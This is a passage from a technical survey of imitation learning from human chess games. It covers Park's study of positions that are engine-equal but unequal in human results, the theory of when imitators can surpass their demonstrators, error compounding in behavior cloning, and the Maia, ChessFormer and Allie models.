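A model that copied gambits from amateur games would learn to play moves that succeed against amateurs. Whether this is a distortion depends on whom the model will play.

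### Positions that are equal only for the engine

In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) asked whether human results are even in positions that an engine rates as equal. He searched Lichess games from October 2025 for common opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero after a deep search. He found 1,661, which players had reached 16.1 million times in the games he analyzed.

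The raw results could be uneven simply because, for example, stronger players tended to have one side. Park therefore predicted White's score in each game from the players' ratings and the time limit, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The average difference for a position is its skew. If White was predicted to score 51% on average and actually scored 53%, the skew is two percentage points in White's favor.

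The median skew was about that size, at 1.8 points. Park estimates that a rating lead of about 100 points raises a player's expected score by ten points, so the median skew is worth a lead of about 18 rating points. The skew favored White in some positions and Black in others.

With so many positions, some would look uneven by chance. To rule this out, Park randomly divided the player accounts into two groups and kept only games between accounts in the same group. He measured each position's skew separately in each group, so no account contributed to both measurements. He also compared each position only with others from the same opening, which removed any advantage shared by the whole opening.

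Park then measured how well the skews in one group predicted those in the other, and found a slope of 0.69. A slope of one would mean that differences in skew between positions carried over in full from the first group to the second, and a slope of zero would mean that the first group's skews didn't help predict the second's. When he shuffled the second group's skews among positions from the same opening, none of 1,000 shuffles produced a slope as high as 0.69.

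The slope is below one largely because the skews contain measurement error. A position that looked very uneven in one group partly by luck will tend to look less uneven in the other. Among the 150 most common positions, where luck matters least, the slope was 0.94. Park repeated the analysis with games from June 2026, and the October skews predicted the June ones with a slope of 0.90. The relationship was just as strong in games between accounts that were not in the October analysis.

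Small differences in the engine's scores don't explain the result, since they accounted for about 2% of the variation in skew within openings. A different engine, Leela Chess Zero, also rated all but one of the positions close to equal.

Most skews are small, but 71 positions favored the same side by at least five points in both groups. Some are sharp gambits and others are quiet positions with no obvious trap. In these positions, players on the less favored side spent about 4.2 seconds on their next move after adjustment for the time limit, compared with 2.5 seconds for the favored side and 3.2 in similar positions with little skew.

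Engine scores are therefore an incomplete standard for human decisions, even where the engine is most confident. Suppose a player can choose between a position Stockfish scores as equal and one it scores as 10 centipawns better. If people score five points more than expected from the equal position, it may be the better choice against a human, but average centipawn loss would still count choosing it as a small error. This matters little when judging a mistake as large as losing a rook, but it matters for studies that look for patterns in the sum of thousands of small losses.

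Park's results may reflect players' preparation rather than an advantage in the positions themselves. Players choose their openings, and those who enter a particular line may have studied it more than their opponents. If so, they would score better than their ratings predict, in both groups of accounts and in both months. Comparing positions within the same opening removes only part of this problem, because players also specialize in particular variations. The thinking times fit this explanation too, since players can play a prepared line quickly.

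When Park adjusted for accounts that consistently did better or worse than predicted, the slope fell by about a fifth but stayed well above zero. That adjustment can't remove the effect of preparing one specific line, so Park plans an experiment that assigns players to positions at random. If the skews persist there, steering toward the favored side would be good advice for any player facing a human. If they disappear, the advantage belongs only to players who have studied the line.

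## What theory says an imitator inherits

Some errors in human chess vary from player to player, while others are shared by thousands of players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out which kind a model inherits, and tested their theory on models trained on human chess games. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model trained only to imitate outperforms all of its demonstrators.

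### Why exact imitation can't beat the best demonstrator

Suppose k experts supply the training data. For each situation x, one of them, picked at random with equal chances, chooses an action y. If expert i chooses it with probability fᵢ(y|x), the share of the data with action y in situation x is the average

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

In the theory, the learner has unlimited data and can represent any function. Cross-entropy is smallest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, as in the smothered-mate example, so the perfect imitator is f̄.

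Now give each action a reward, such as one for the best move and zero for any other, and write R(f) for the average reward that f earns over the test situations. Transcendence means that the model's R is higher than that of every expert. But the reward of a mixture is the mixture of the rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

A perfect imitator's success rate is the average of its experts' rates, so it can't exceed the best expert's. If three experts find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, their imitator finds it 60% of the time. It matches the best expert only if all three are equally good.

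The proof holds for any reward and any number of experts, whether their errors are random or shared. At temperature 1, an exact imitator makes both kinds of error as often as its average demonstrator. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the data in every situation. Dropping that assumption gives one way an imitator can outperform the demonstrators.

### Low temperature as a vote

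Near temperature zero, the imitator always plays its most probable move instead of choosing moves in the same proportions as the experts. Zhang and colleagues' temperature formula differs slightly from the one in the smothered-mate example, but it has the same limit as temperature approaches zero.

Because the experts contributed equally to the average, the move with the highest probability is the one that would win a vote among them. That move can be right even when each expert is usually wrong. Suppose two experts each give the right answer 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the first always gives one wrong answer and the second always gives a different one. The average puts 40% on the right answer and 30% on each wrong one. At temperature 1 the imitator is right 40% of the time, like the experts, but at a temperature near zero it is almost always right.

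Zhang and colleagues prove that the model outperforms every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable action. They give two cases in which this holds, one of which is a single expert who sometimes acts at random and otherwise acts perfectly. The random choices are spread evenly over all the actions, so the right action remains the most probable.

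In the other case, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere. With ten experts and five possible answers, the one who knows the area adds 10 percentage points to the right answer, and the nine guessers together add 18 points to each answer. The right answer gets 28% and each wrong one 18%, so one knowledgeable expert in ten is enough to make the right answer the most likely.

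This result is fragile, however. If the nine others all slightly favor the same wrong answer, choosing it 30% of the time instead of 20%, that answer gets 27% of the total and the right answer gets just under 26%, so the vote is wrong every time.

When each situation has one right answer, the vote's accuracy is the share of situations in which that answer is the most common. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) derives the same limit for votes among repeated answers from one language model. For the vote to beat every demonstrator, this share must be higher than the best demonstrator's accuracy, not just the average demonstrator's.

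Voting can at most double the average expert's error rate. When the most common answer is wrong, at most half the experts chose the right one, so at least half of them erred. Experts with a 5% error rate could therefore produce a model with an error rate of up to 10%, but only if their errors were concentrated in situations where about half of them err.

This guarantee fails when there are several right answers, because the players who choose correctly can be divided among them. In the endgame example with three winning moves, 69% of players chose a winning move, but the other 31% all chose the same blunder. The blunder was therefore the most common single move, and the imitator threw away the win every time.

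Imitation can run into trouble when a question has several correct answers, even if the demonstrators never make mistakes. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that a demonstration shows one correct answer but not which others are correct. One of their examples has three possible answers and two kinds of task. In the first kind, answer 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the second kind, answers 2 and 3 are always correct and answer 1 is always wrong.

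A learner who saw all the right answers to a single question would know which kind of task it was and could answer every later question correctly. But if the demonstrator never gives answer 1, the data can look the same for both kinds of task. The learner then can't tell whether answer 1 is always right or always wrong, and more examples from the same demonstrator don't help.

### An example with trap positions

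An invented example shows how random and shared errors combine. A fraction q of positions are traps, and the rest are ordinary. In ordinary positions, each expert finds the best move 60% of the time and makes each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. In trap positions, 35% of experts find the best move, 55% choose the same wrong move, and 10% choose another wrong move.

An expert finds the best move with probability

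0.6(1 − q) + 0.35q = 0.6 − 0.25q

An imitator that always plays the most common move is right in every ordinary position and wrong in every trap, so it scores 1 − q. The table shows the results when one position in five is a trap.

| Temperature | Ordinary positions | Traps | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the experts) | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 28% | 78% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

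The model beats its demonstrators overall, scoring 0.80 against their 0.55, but does worse than all of them in traps. Its advantage shrinks as the share of traps, q, rises, and vanishes when 1 − q = 0.6 − 0.25q, at q of about 0.53. An opponent who knew the traps could exploit this by steering the game toward them. If 60% of positions were traps, the model would score 0.40, below the experts' 0.45.

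More games don't raise the cap of 1 − q. Suppose the model learned each position only from the moves recorded there. With one recorded move per position, it would be right in 35% of traps, but with 100, the best move would happen to be the most common in fewer than 2% of them. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that when a model votes among its own independent answers, and a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right one falls to zero as the number of votes grows.

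Adding different demonstrators can lift the cap, and the improvement is sudden. Suppose a second group of players does no better in ordinary positions, but in traps finds the best move 60% of the time and makes the usual mistake only 20% of the time. If this group supplies less than a third of the data, the low-temperature model still errs in every trap. Once its share passes a third, the best move becomes the most common one in traps, and the model plays it every time. Traps can't be identified from the first group's data alone, because the most common move has a similar share in both kinds of position, 60% in ordinary ones and 55% in traps.

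Real chess models can't learn from a separate vote among experts in each position because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, few positions recur after about move 15. The model has to generalize from other positions. The theory assumes that all experts face the same situations and that test situations resemble training ones. It doesn't cover what happens when a model treats a trap as similar to positions where the tempting move is right.

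### Correlated errors and shared mistakes

A majority vote can succeed even when experts' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) analyzes votes among people who share causes of error, such as the same training. With a correlation of 0.1 between voters, the vote share of a thousand-member committee varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. But if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong in every situation, a large enough committee still gets the right answer. It fails in situations where the shared cause pushes each voter's chance of being right below one half. As the committee grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of such situations, which plays the same role as q.

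*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a case in which shared mistakes made a vote among language models less accurate than the best single model. The vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They would sometimes agree by chance, because a multiple-choice test offers few wrong options, but shared mistakes can outvote a correct answer whatever their cause. The models were already trained when they voted, so the result is about voting and doesn't show how often human demonstrators share mistakes.

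### Three routes past the demonstrators

Voting is only one way an imitator can outperform the people it learned from. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three: skill denoising, which averages out random errors; skill selection, which draws on each expert where that expert is strong; and skill generalization, which combines knowledge that no single expert has in full.

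They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. They kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that the language models they trained could not already know the answers. A fact links two entities, such as a person and a birthplace. An expert who has a fact wrong names a different entity of the same type, so a wrong birthplace is still a place.

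In the denoising experiment, each expert knew the same fraction of the facts and made independent random errors on the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as the proof for exact imitators predicts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. If those 80 had all held the same false belief, the model would have learned it.

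### Drawing on each expert's specialty

Selection becomes possible when experts don't contribute equally to every topic. Abreu and colleagues write g(a|x) for the probability that expert a, and not expert b, supplied the data on question x. With r standing for each expert's expected reward, they show that transcendence with two experts requires

E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, each expert must tend to write more on the questions where that expert is better. The proof compares the mixture with each expert in turn. For the mixture to beat a, the average of g(b|x)(r_x(b) − r_x(a)) must be positive, and for it to beat b, so must the average of g(a|x)(r_x(a) − r_x(b)). Adding the two gives the condition.

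Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 40% of medical ones, a doctor is the reverse, and half of the test questions concern each field. Either expert alone scores 65%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal training material and the doctor writes the rest, and the shares are reversed for medicine, an exact imitator is right on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of questions in both fields. It beats both experts even at temperature 1, because each expert writes most of the material in the field they know better. The imitator would score 65% if each expert wrote half the material in both fields, and 50% if each wrote only 20% of the material in their own field.

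The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the first expert is right on 90% of questions in both fields, while the second is right on 50% in one field and 80% in the other. The first expert writes 80% of the material in the field where the second scores 50%, and the second writes 80% of the material in the other field. The condition holds, but the imitator scores 82%, less than the 90% it would have scored by copying the first expert alone.

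In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of all the facts. A parameter α controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. If an expert was right about a topic with probability s, it wrote down a fact that came up from that topic with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts never wrote about topics they knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, they still wrote down 20% of the facts that came up from such topics.

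With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate at either level of knowledge, and accuracy rose with α. The experiment tested only α from 0.8 to 1, so it doesn't show what happens when people write freely about things they don't understand.

### Combining what the experts know

The third route lets a model give answers that no expert could have given. One expert might know which town a singer was born in, and another might know which river runs through that town. Neither can name the river that runs through the singer's birthplace, but a model that learned from both might.

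Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts from many experts. They also included up to 80,000 two-step facts in which one expert knew both steps, so that the model could learn the form of a two-step question. They then tested the model on two-step questions whose steps came from different experts.

The model got 34% right, even though it knew the single facts almost perfectly. A baseline that relied on shortcuts, such as guessing the river mentioned most often, got 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out its reasoning and name the town first raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the steps turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

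They acknowledge that their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a model acquires a skill none of its demonstrators has. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that averaging out errors gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. In the trap example, selection could help if some experts specialized in traps, and generalization could help if the experts' knowledge of other positions implied the right move. If neither is true, the model needs information from another source.

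An imitator may be able to surpass its experts by trying things out, which it can't do if it learns only from recorded choices. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that imitates experts but also earns a bonus for exploring situations the demonstrations don't cover. It outperformed its experts on Atari games and simulated robot control.

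### Cunningham's model of imitation

Cunningham (2023) had earlier proposed five mechanisms in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. The first three (noise, specialization and interpolation) closely match the three routes, but in his model answers are numbers, which changes how errors cancel.

When answers are numbers, a model can give the average of people's answers. Averaging more answers shrinks the random part of people's errors but leaves the bias they share, which is the numerical counterpart of the trap cap. Suppose people's estimates are too high by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. One person's squared error then averages 3² + 4² = 25. The average of many people's answers has a squared error of about 9, and more data from the same people won't reduce it below that.

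Cunningham's interpolation example shows why combining knowledge differs from averaging opinions. Each question in it adds or subtracts three hidden weights, say 5, 2 and 1.

- The first person learns that 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. This is enough to work out that the second weight is 2, but the first and third could be any two numbers that add up to 6.
- The second person learns that 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. This person can work out that the third weight is 1, but knows only that the first two add up to 7.

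Suppose a new question is what the first weight minus the other two equals. The correct answer is 2. If each person evenly splits the sum of the two weights they don't know, as Cunningham's model assumes, the first person answers 3 − 2 − 3 = −2 and the second answers 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 = −1. No average of −2 and −1 gives the right answer, but a model trained on both people's records can work out all three weights and answer 2.

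This works because both people wrote down only what they had observed. Cunningham conjectures that if they had also written down their guesses for every other question, the model would learn the average of their estimated weights. It would then answer 2.5 to the first person's second question, even though that person knew the true answer was 4. In his view, language models do well because people mostly write about what they know. He expects poor results on topics such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write most may be the least accurate.

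Cunningham's two other mechanisms go beyond the three routes. First, a model may have different prior assumptions from its demonstrators, and so find a pattern in their records that they missed. A model trained on astronomical records, for example, might predict a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham gives no clear example of a language model beating people through better priors. Second, people have tacit knowledge, which they use without being able to explain. Someone may recognize persuasive writing without being able to produce it, and a model that has learned to predict that person's judgments could search for text they would rate highly. This search goes beyond imitation, because the model no longer produces what the demonstrators would have produced.

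Cunningham distinguishes four standards for calling a model superhuman. Its error can be smaller than people's average error, the error of their averaged answer, the best person's error, or the error of whichever person is best on each question. Transcendence corresponds to the third. He argues that a model can meet the first three by reducing noise and combining specialties, but needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to meet the fourth. The standards can be far apart. In the Colombian law results, the vote scored 84.3%, the best model 90.5%, and the best choice of model for each question 98.4%.

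### Copying errors that grow with the length of the task

The decisions discussed so far were independent, but in a game, one badly copied move can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose the model departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the model's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

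T²ε

One factor of T appears because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and the other because a mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. If the model copies each move wrongly with probability 1% and is lost after its first error, it will on average be lost for about 7 moves of a 40-move game and about 25 moves of an 80-move game. If it recovered at once from every error, the averages would be only 0.4 and 0.8 moves.

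*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced Dataset Aggregation, in which the expert also labels situations that the learner reached. With enough rounds of labeling, the main term in the bound falls to uTε, where ε is now the error rate in those situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward. When the expert can quickly repair any mistake, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But a chess expert who takes over a queen down will probably still lose the game, so the method helps much less in such positions.

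Later work found that the squared growth depends on how the model learns. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behavioral cloning with the cross-entropy penalty, using the same network at every step. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the network can represent that expert exactly, the gap in total reward is at most about

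R × ln(number of possible policies) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded games, and a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. The length of the task doesn't appear. A chess game is worth at most one point however long it lasts, so longer games needn't make the gap larger. If every step brings its own reward, R grows with T and so does the bound, but without the square. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap didn't grow as the tasks became longer.

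Error again grows with the square of the task's length if each step has its own separate policy and its own reward. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) found that, in the worst case, questioning the expert during training didn't improve on behavioral cloning. Foster and colleagues also show that squared growth can be unavoidable when the expert chooses at random among actions and every step brings a reward. For continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues informally that some dependence on length may be unavoidable, because training on the expert's movements confirms only that the model matches the expert close to those movements.

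The more favorable results assume that the network can represent the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the case where it can't, measuring how far the model's distribution over whole sequences is from the expert's. Even if some setting of the network's weights comes close to the expert, training it to predict one step at a time can select a setting whose squared distance is larger by a factor that grows with T. They prove that no method that simply adds up a penalty for each step can avoid this in the worst case. A different method avoids it in principle but requires too much computation to use in practice.

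All these bounds measure the gap between the model and its demonstrator, so a model that closed it would still make the demonstrator's errors. If the network can represent the demonstrator, more training games shrink the gap, so errors in copying don't cap performance. Otherwise, part of the gap remains however many training games there are, and reducing it takes a better network or a different training method.

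## Models trained on human chess games

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with ChessFormer, a family of language models that learned chess by imitating amateurs. If the amateurs' errors are mostly random, such a model should outplay all of them when sampled near temperature zero, but not at temperature 1.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

The researchers trained separate models on Lichess games played from January to October 2023 by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It received the games as text and learned to predict the next character. It never received the rules of chess or a picture of the board, so it had to infer the position of the pieces from the moves.

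Each model then played 300 games against three weakened levels of Stockfish. The researchers had estimated the ratings of these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 from games against other programs on Lichess. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. They exceeded their limits only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model limited to 1500 never exceeded its limit. The ratings are approximate, since ChessFormer didn't play people and the estimates for the Stockfish levels could be off by about 50 points, but an error of that size is far too small to explain why the model limited to 1000 exceeded its limit by nearly 500 points.

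To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model played near temperature zero. For each position in those games, they also sampled 100 moves from the same model at temperature 1, then used Stockfish to evaluate all the moves.

| Temperature | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
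| 1 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but it made little difference in most positions and added more than five points in some. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move, which a low temperature would usually filter out. Zhang and colleagues think the positions with large gains are probably the ones that decide games, though they didn't check this against the results.

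Even near temperature zero, the model chose a different move from Stockfish's first choice in seven positions out of ten. Many of those moves would have been nearly as good. The rest could be errors that most of the amateurs make or failures to copy what the amateurs played, and the table doesn't show which are which.

### Why the 1500 model didn't improve on its players

Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 are like noisy versions of players rated 1500, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 is not just noise. Averaging out the noise would then help much more at 1000 than at 1500.

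They checked this by measuring how varied the players' moves were. Their measure is 0 if everyone in a position plays the same move and 1 if the choices are spread evenly over all legal moves. For each rating limit, they sampled a million games and used the roughly 3,000 positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Variety fell as the rating limit rose.

*Otter* offers some independent support. Its model, which uses the players' ratings, recent moves and clock times, correctly predicts 49.5% of moves by players rated below 1100, 55.4% by those rated 1500 to 1599 and 57.4% by those rated 1900 to 1999. Weaker players are harder to predict, as we would expect if more of their choices are random.

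However, variety doesn't always come from random error, since players who choose among four good openings add to it without making any mistakes. The measure also covers mostly openings and some endgames, because other positions rarely recur. In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues controlled the errors directly by having five artificial experts sort data into ten categories, each using the correct rule with random noise added. A model trained on their answers beat the best expert when the noise was large and the temperature was low.

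Network size may also explain the 1500 result. The other two models ended up near 1500 too, so a network of that size may not be able to play much better from text alone. Training a larger network on the same games would help to test this. If it also stopped at 1500, the players' errors would be a more likely explanation.

### Clock pressure and fatigue

ChessFormer doesn't get tired or run short of time at any temperature, so this advantage over human players can't explain why the same model improves when the temperature falls. The advantage alone might make a model stronger than the people it imitates, but it wasn't enough to lift the ChessFormer models above their rating limits at temperature 1.

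Lowering the temperature could also reduce the network's own copying mistakes, since these probably get low probabilities too. However, removing all of them would only make the model a perfect imitator, which Zhang and colleagues proved can't beat its best demonstrator. To play much better than every player in the data, the model must also avoid some of the players' errors.

Some of those errors came from clock pressure. A model that isn't told how much time the players had left will blend their hurried and unhurried moves. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared the quality of human and model moves in 329,000 positions. When players were critically short of time, a model without clock information lost 14.9 centipawns less per move than they did, even at temperature 1. With clock times, the model's loss per move was within 1.4 centipawns of theirs.

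The researchers then took 183,426 positions in which players were in time trouble and told the second model that there was plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell from about the human level to 9.0%. So a model can learn that people play worse in a hurry, but whether it also plays worse depends on the clock time it receives.

### The Maia models

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether imitation could produce stronger play. The Maia project instead set out to predict what move a player of a given strength would make.

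*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* describes the first version, a set of nine networks trained on 12 million Lichess games each. Each network learned from games in which both players' ratings fell in the same 100-point range, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. The researchers left out the fastest games and any moves made after a player had less than 30 seconds left. The networks received the current position and the last six moves by each side.

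The best Maia network matched 52.9% of human moves. Stockfish matched at most 41% and Leela, a program trained by self-play, at most 46%. Each Maia network did best on players close to the level it was trained on, so it had learned something specific to that level. But the differences between levels were modest, and the networks trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions.

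*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one, trained on 169 million games, that takes both players' ratings as input. Often, one of the separate networks had found the right move, the next stronger one had missed it, and the one after that had found it again. The probability of the correct move rose steadily from the weakest network to the strongest in only 1% of positions. Maia-2 raised this to 27%.

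In some endings, stronger amateurs blunder more often than weaker ones, so a model that shows play improving steadily with rating is not always accurate. Tang and colleagues designed Maia-2 to encourage its predictions to change smoothly with rating but didn't force them to, so that it could still learn such exceptions. They don't report whether it did.

*Chessformer*, which is unrelated to the similarly named ChessFormer, describes the training of Maia-3. The model takes as input both players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it. Most online players have mid-level ratings, so the researchers sampled the games to give every rating level equal weight. Like the first Maia, Maia-3 wasn't trained on moves made under severe time pressure.

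The table compares several models on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. For the original Maia, it uses whichever of the nine networks is closest to the player's rating.

| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
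| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

*Otter*, which has only 15 million parameters, matched 55.2% of human moves, but it was tested on a different set of positions, so its score isn't directly comparable. A version of the same network without past moves or clock times matched 47.6%. Adding the last 20 moves raised this by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the clock by another 2.4. Another model, *UniMaia* (2026), lets users steer a chess network with written prompts.

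None of these models could reach 100% accuracy, because people play different moves in the same position. In the smothered-mate position, the best possible prediction would match only 68% of the players. These scores also count only a model's top choice, so a model can improve its score by getting better at identifying the most popular move while remaining poor at estimating how often people play the others, including the mistakes.

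Like ChessFormer, the Maia networks play better than the people they learned from. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. On Lichess, the bot based on this network has had a classical rating of 1582 and a rapid rating of 1510. Since the network plays its most probable move, averaging out random errors would explain a rating some 400 points above that of the players it learned from, but nobody has published ratings for the same bot at temperature 1 for comparison. The training data also left out moves people made in severe time trouble, so freedom from time pressure may also have helped.

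### Allie and what search adds

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind ChessFormer, introduced Allie in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained it on 91 million fast games to predict the next move, how long the player would think about it, and who would win. Like Maia-2 and Maia-3, Allie takes both players' ratings into account.

The second and third predictions let Allie search through sequences of moves, guided by the moves it predicts people would consider and its estimates of who would win from the resulting positions. The adaptive version tries an average of 50 sequences per move, and the number depends on how long a person would probably think.

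The researchers tested several versions in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The table shows how well each version performed against players rated about 2500.

| Version of Allie | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no search | 2136 |
| Most probable move for a 2500-rated player, no search | 2260 |
| The same amount of search on every move | 2318 |
| More search where people think longer | 2528 |

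Always playing the most probable move helped, but the model still played about 240 rating points below the players it was set to imitate. ChessFormer and the 1100 Maia, by contrast, played hundreds of points above the players they imitated. Strong players make fewer random errors, so averaging their moves improves play less. They also calculate specific lines, and a network that produces each move in a single pass may not be able to reproduce the results of those calculations.

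Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that, without search, the models lost pieces in ways that strong players don't. These blunders are failures to copy strong players rather than errors inherited from them. Search removed enough blunders to close the gap with strong players, but it also gave Allie information that the human moves it was trained on don't contain. Allie's estimates of who is winning come from the results of games, and the rules of chess let it check what could happen next.

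Adding search barely changed how often Allie matched human moves, and improved it only for players rated 2300 or higher. In the first Maia study, adding search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the players in that study were rated between 1100 and 1999 and probably calculated less. The two programs also used different search methods, so the players' strength may not fully explain the different results.

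### Human habits in Maia's moves

The developers' website, Maia Chess, states that Maia shows common human biases and makes many of the same mistakes as people. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested for some of these biases by comparing Maia's 1900 network with a version of Leela that had learned only from self-play. The two were about equally strong, scoring 0.40 and 0.35 points per game against the same weak version of Stockfish, so differences in how they play are unlikely to come from skill.

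They had the two programs play as a team, choosing at random between their suggestions whenever they disagreed. They then compared 10,000 pairs of conflicting suggestions, looking for signs of biases described in a book on moves players tend to overlook.

- Maia suggested more captures and checks, which fits the claim that people are drawn to aggressive moves.
- It castled more often and made more moves with knights, bishops and queens, in keeping with the standard advice to protect the king and bring the pieces into play.
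- It suggested fewer moves on the sides of the board, which fits the claim that people concentrate on the center.
- It was no less willing than Leela to move pieces backward, although chess teachers say that people overlook retreats.

These differences in habits don't show that Maia's moves were wrong. Castling is usually a good move, and Leela may castle too rarely. The last result also doesn't rule out a bias against retreats, because Shoresh and Loewenstein counted all backward moves. They would have needed to count how often each program missed a backward move when it was the best one.

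Another part of the study does suggest that the two programs make different mistakes. When a strong version of Stockfish chose between their suggestions, the team scored about 0.50, well above either program alone. Choosing moves by simulating how the game would continue against the opponent's actual program raised the score to 0.80. Leela, an equally strong program with no human training, could therefore avoid many of Maia's errors, and Maia could avoid many of Leela's. This doesn't establish that Maia got its errors from people, since any two networks trained in different ways might have different weaknesses.

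### Which errors survive

Maia's tendency to castle and *Otter*'s failure to predict blunders can have the same cause. A model that always plays its most probable move will castle every time in a position where 55% of players castle. It will also never blunder in a position where only a few players blunder, each in a different way, because none of those blunders is the most probable move.

Shoresh and Loewenstein found widely taught habits in Maia. Many players would follow these habits in the same position, while most blunders are rarer.

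This might also explain the mixed results on the direction of moves. Players who overlook a good retreat could split among many forward moves, leaving the retreat as the most common choice. The model would then play the retreat, and the bias would disappear.

*Otter* attributes the underprediction of blunders to their rarity, but whether players make the same blunder should also matter. When most players would make the same blunder, a good predictor should choose it, as Maia-2 often does at its lowest rating setting. Underprediction should therefore be greater where players blunder in different ways than where they make the same mistake. *Otter*'s published results combine the two cases.

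Some positions do cause trouble for many people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* also describes a network trained on about a million positions that had each come up more than ten times. The network predicted whether more than 10% of the players facing a position would blunder, and it was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But players may still blunder in different ways in the same position, which this test doesn't measure.

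### Mistakes that belong to one player

An error that one person makes habitually can still cancel out across a large group. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started with the 1900 Maia network and trained a separate copy on the games of each of 400 players. The copies matched their own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best standard Maia did, and they were also better at predicting that player's blunders.

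The researchers then took 100 games by an unknown player from this group and looked for the copy that predicted the moves best. This identified the right player 98.3% of the time. When they used only moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, the figure was 98.9%.

Players therefore seem to repeat the same kinds of mistake. Part of the effect may come from their openings, though, because someone who always plays the same opening will keep blundering in similar positions. In the test that used all moves, not just blunders, accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers ignored roughly the first 15 moves by each side. They don't report the same check for blunders alone.

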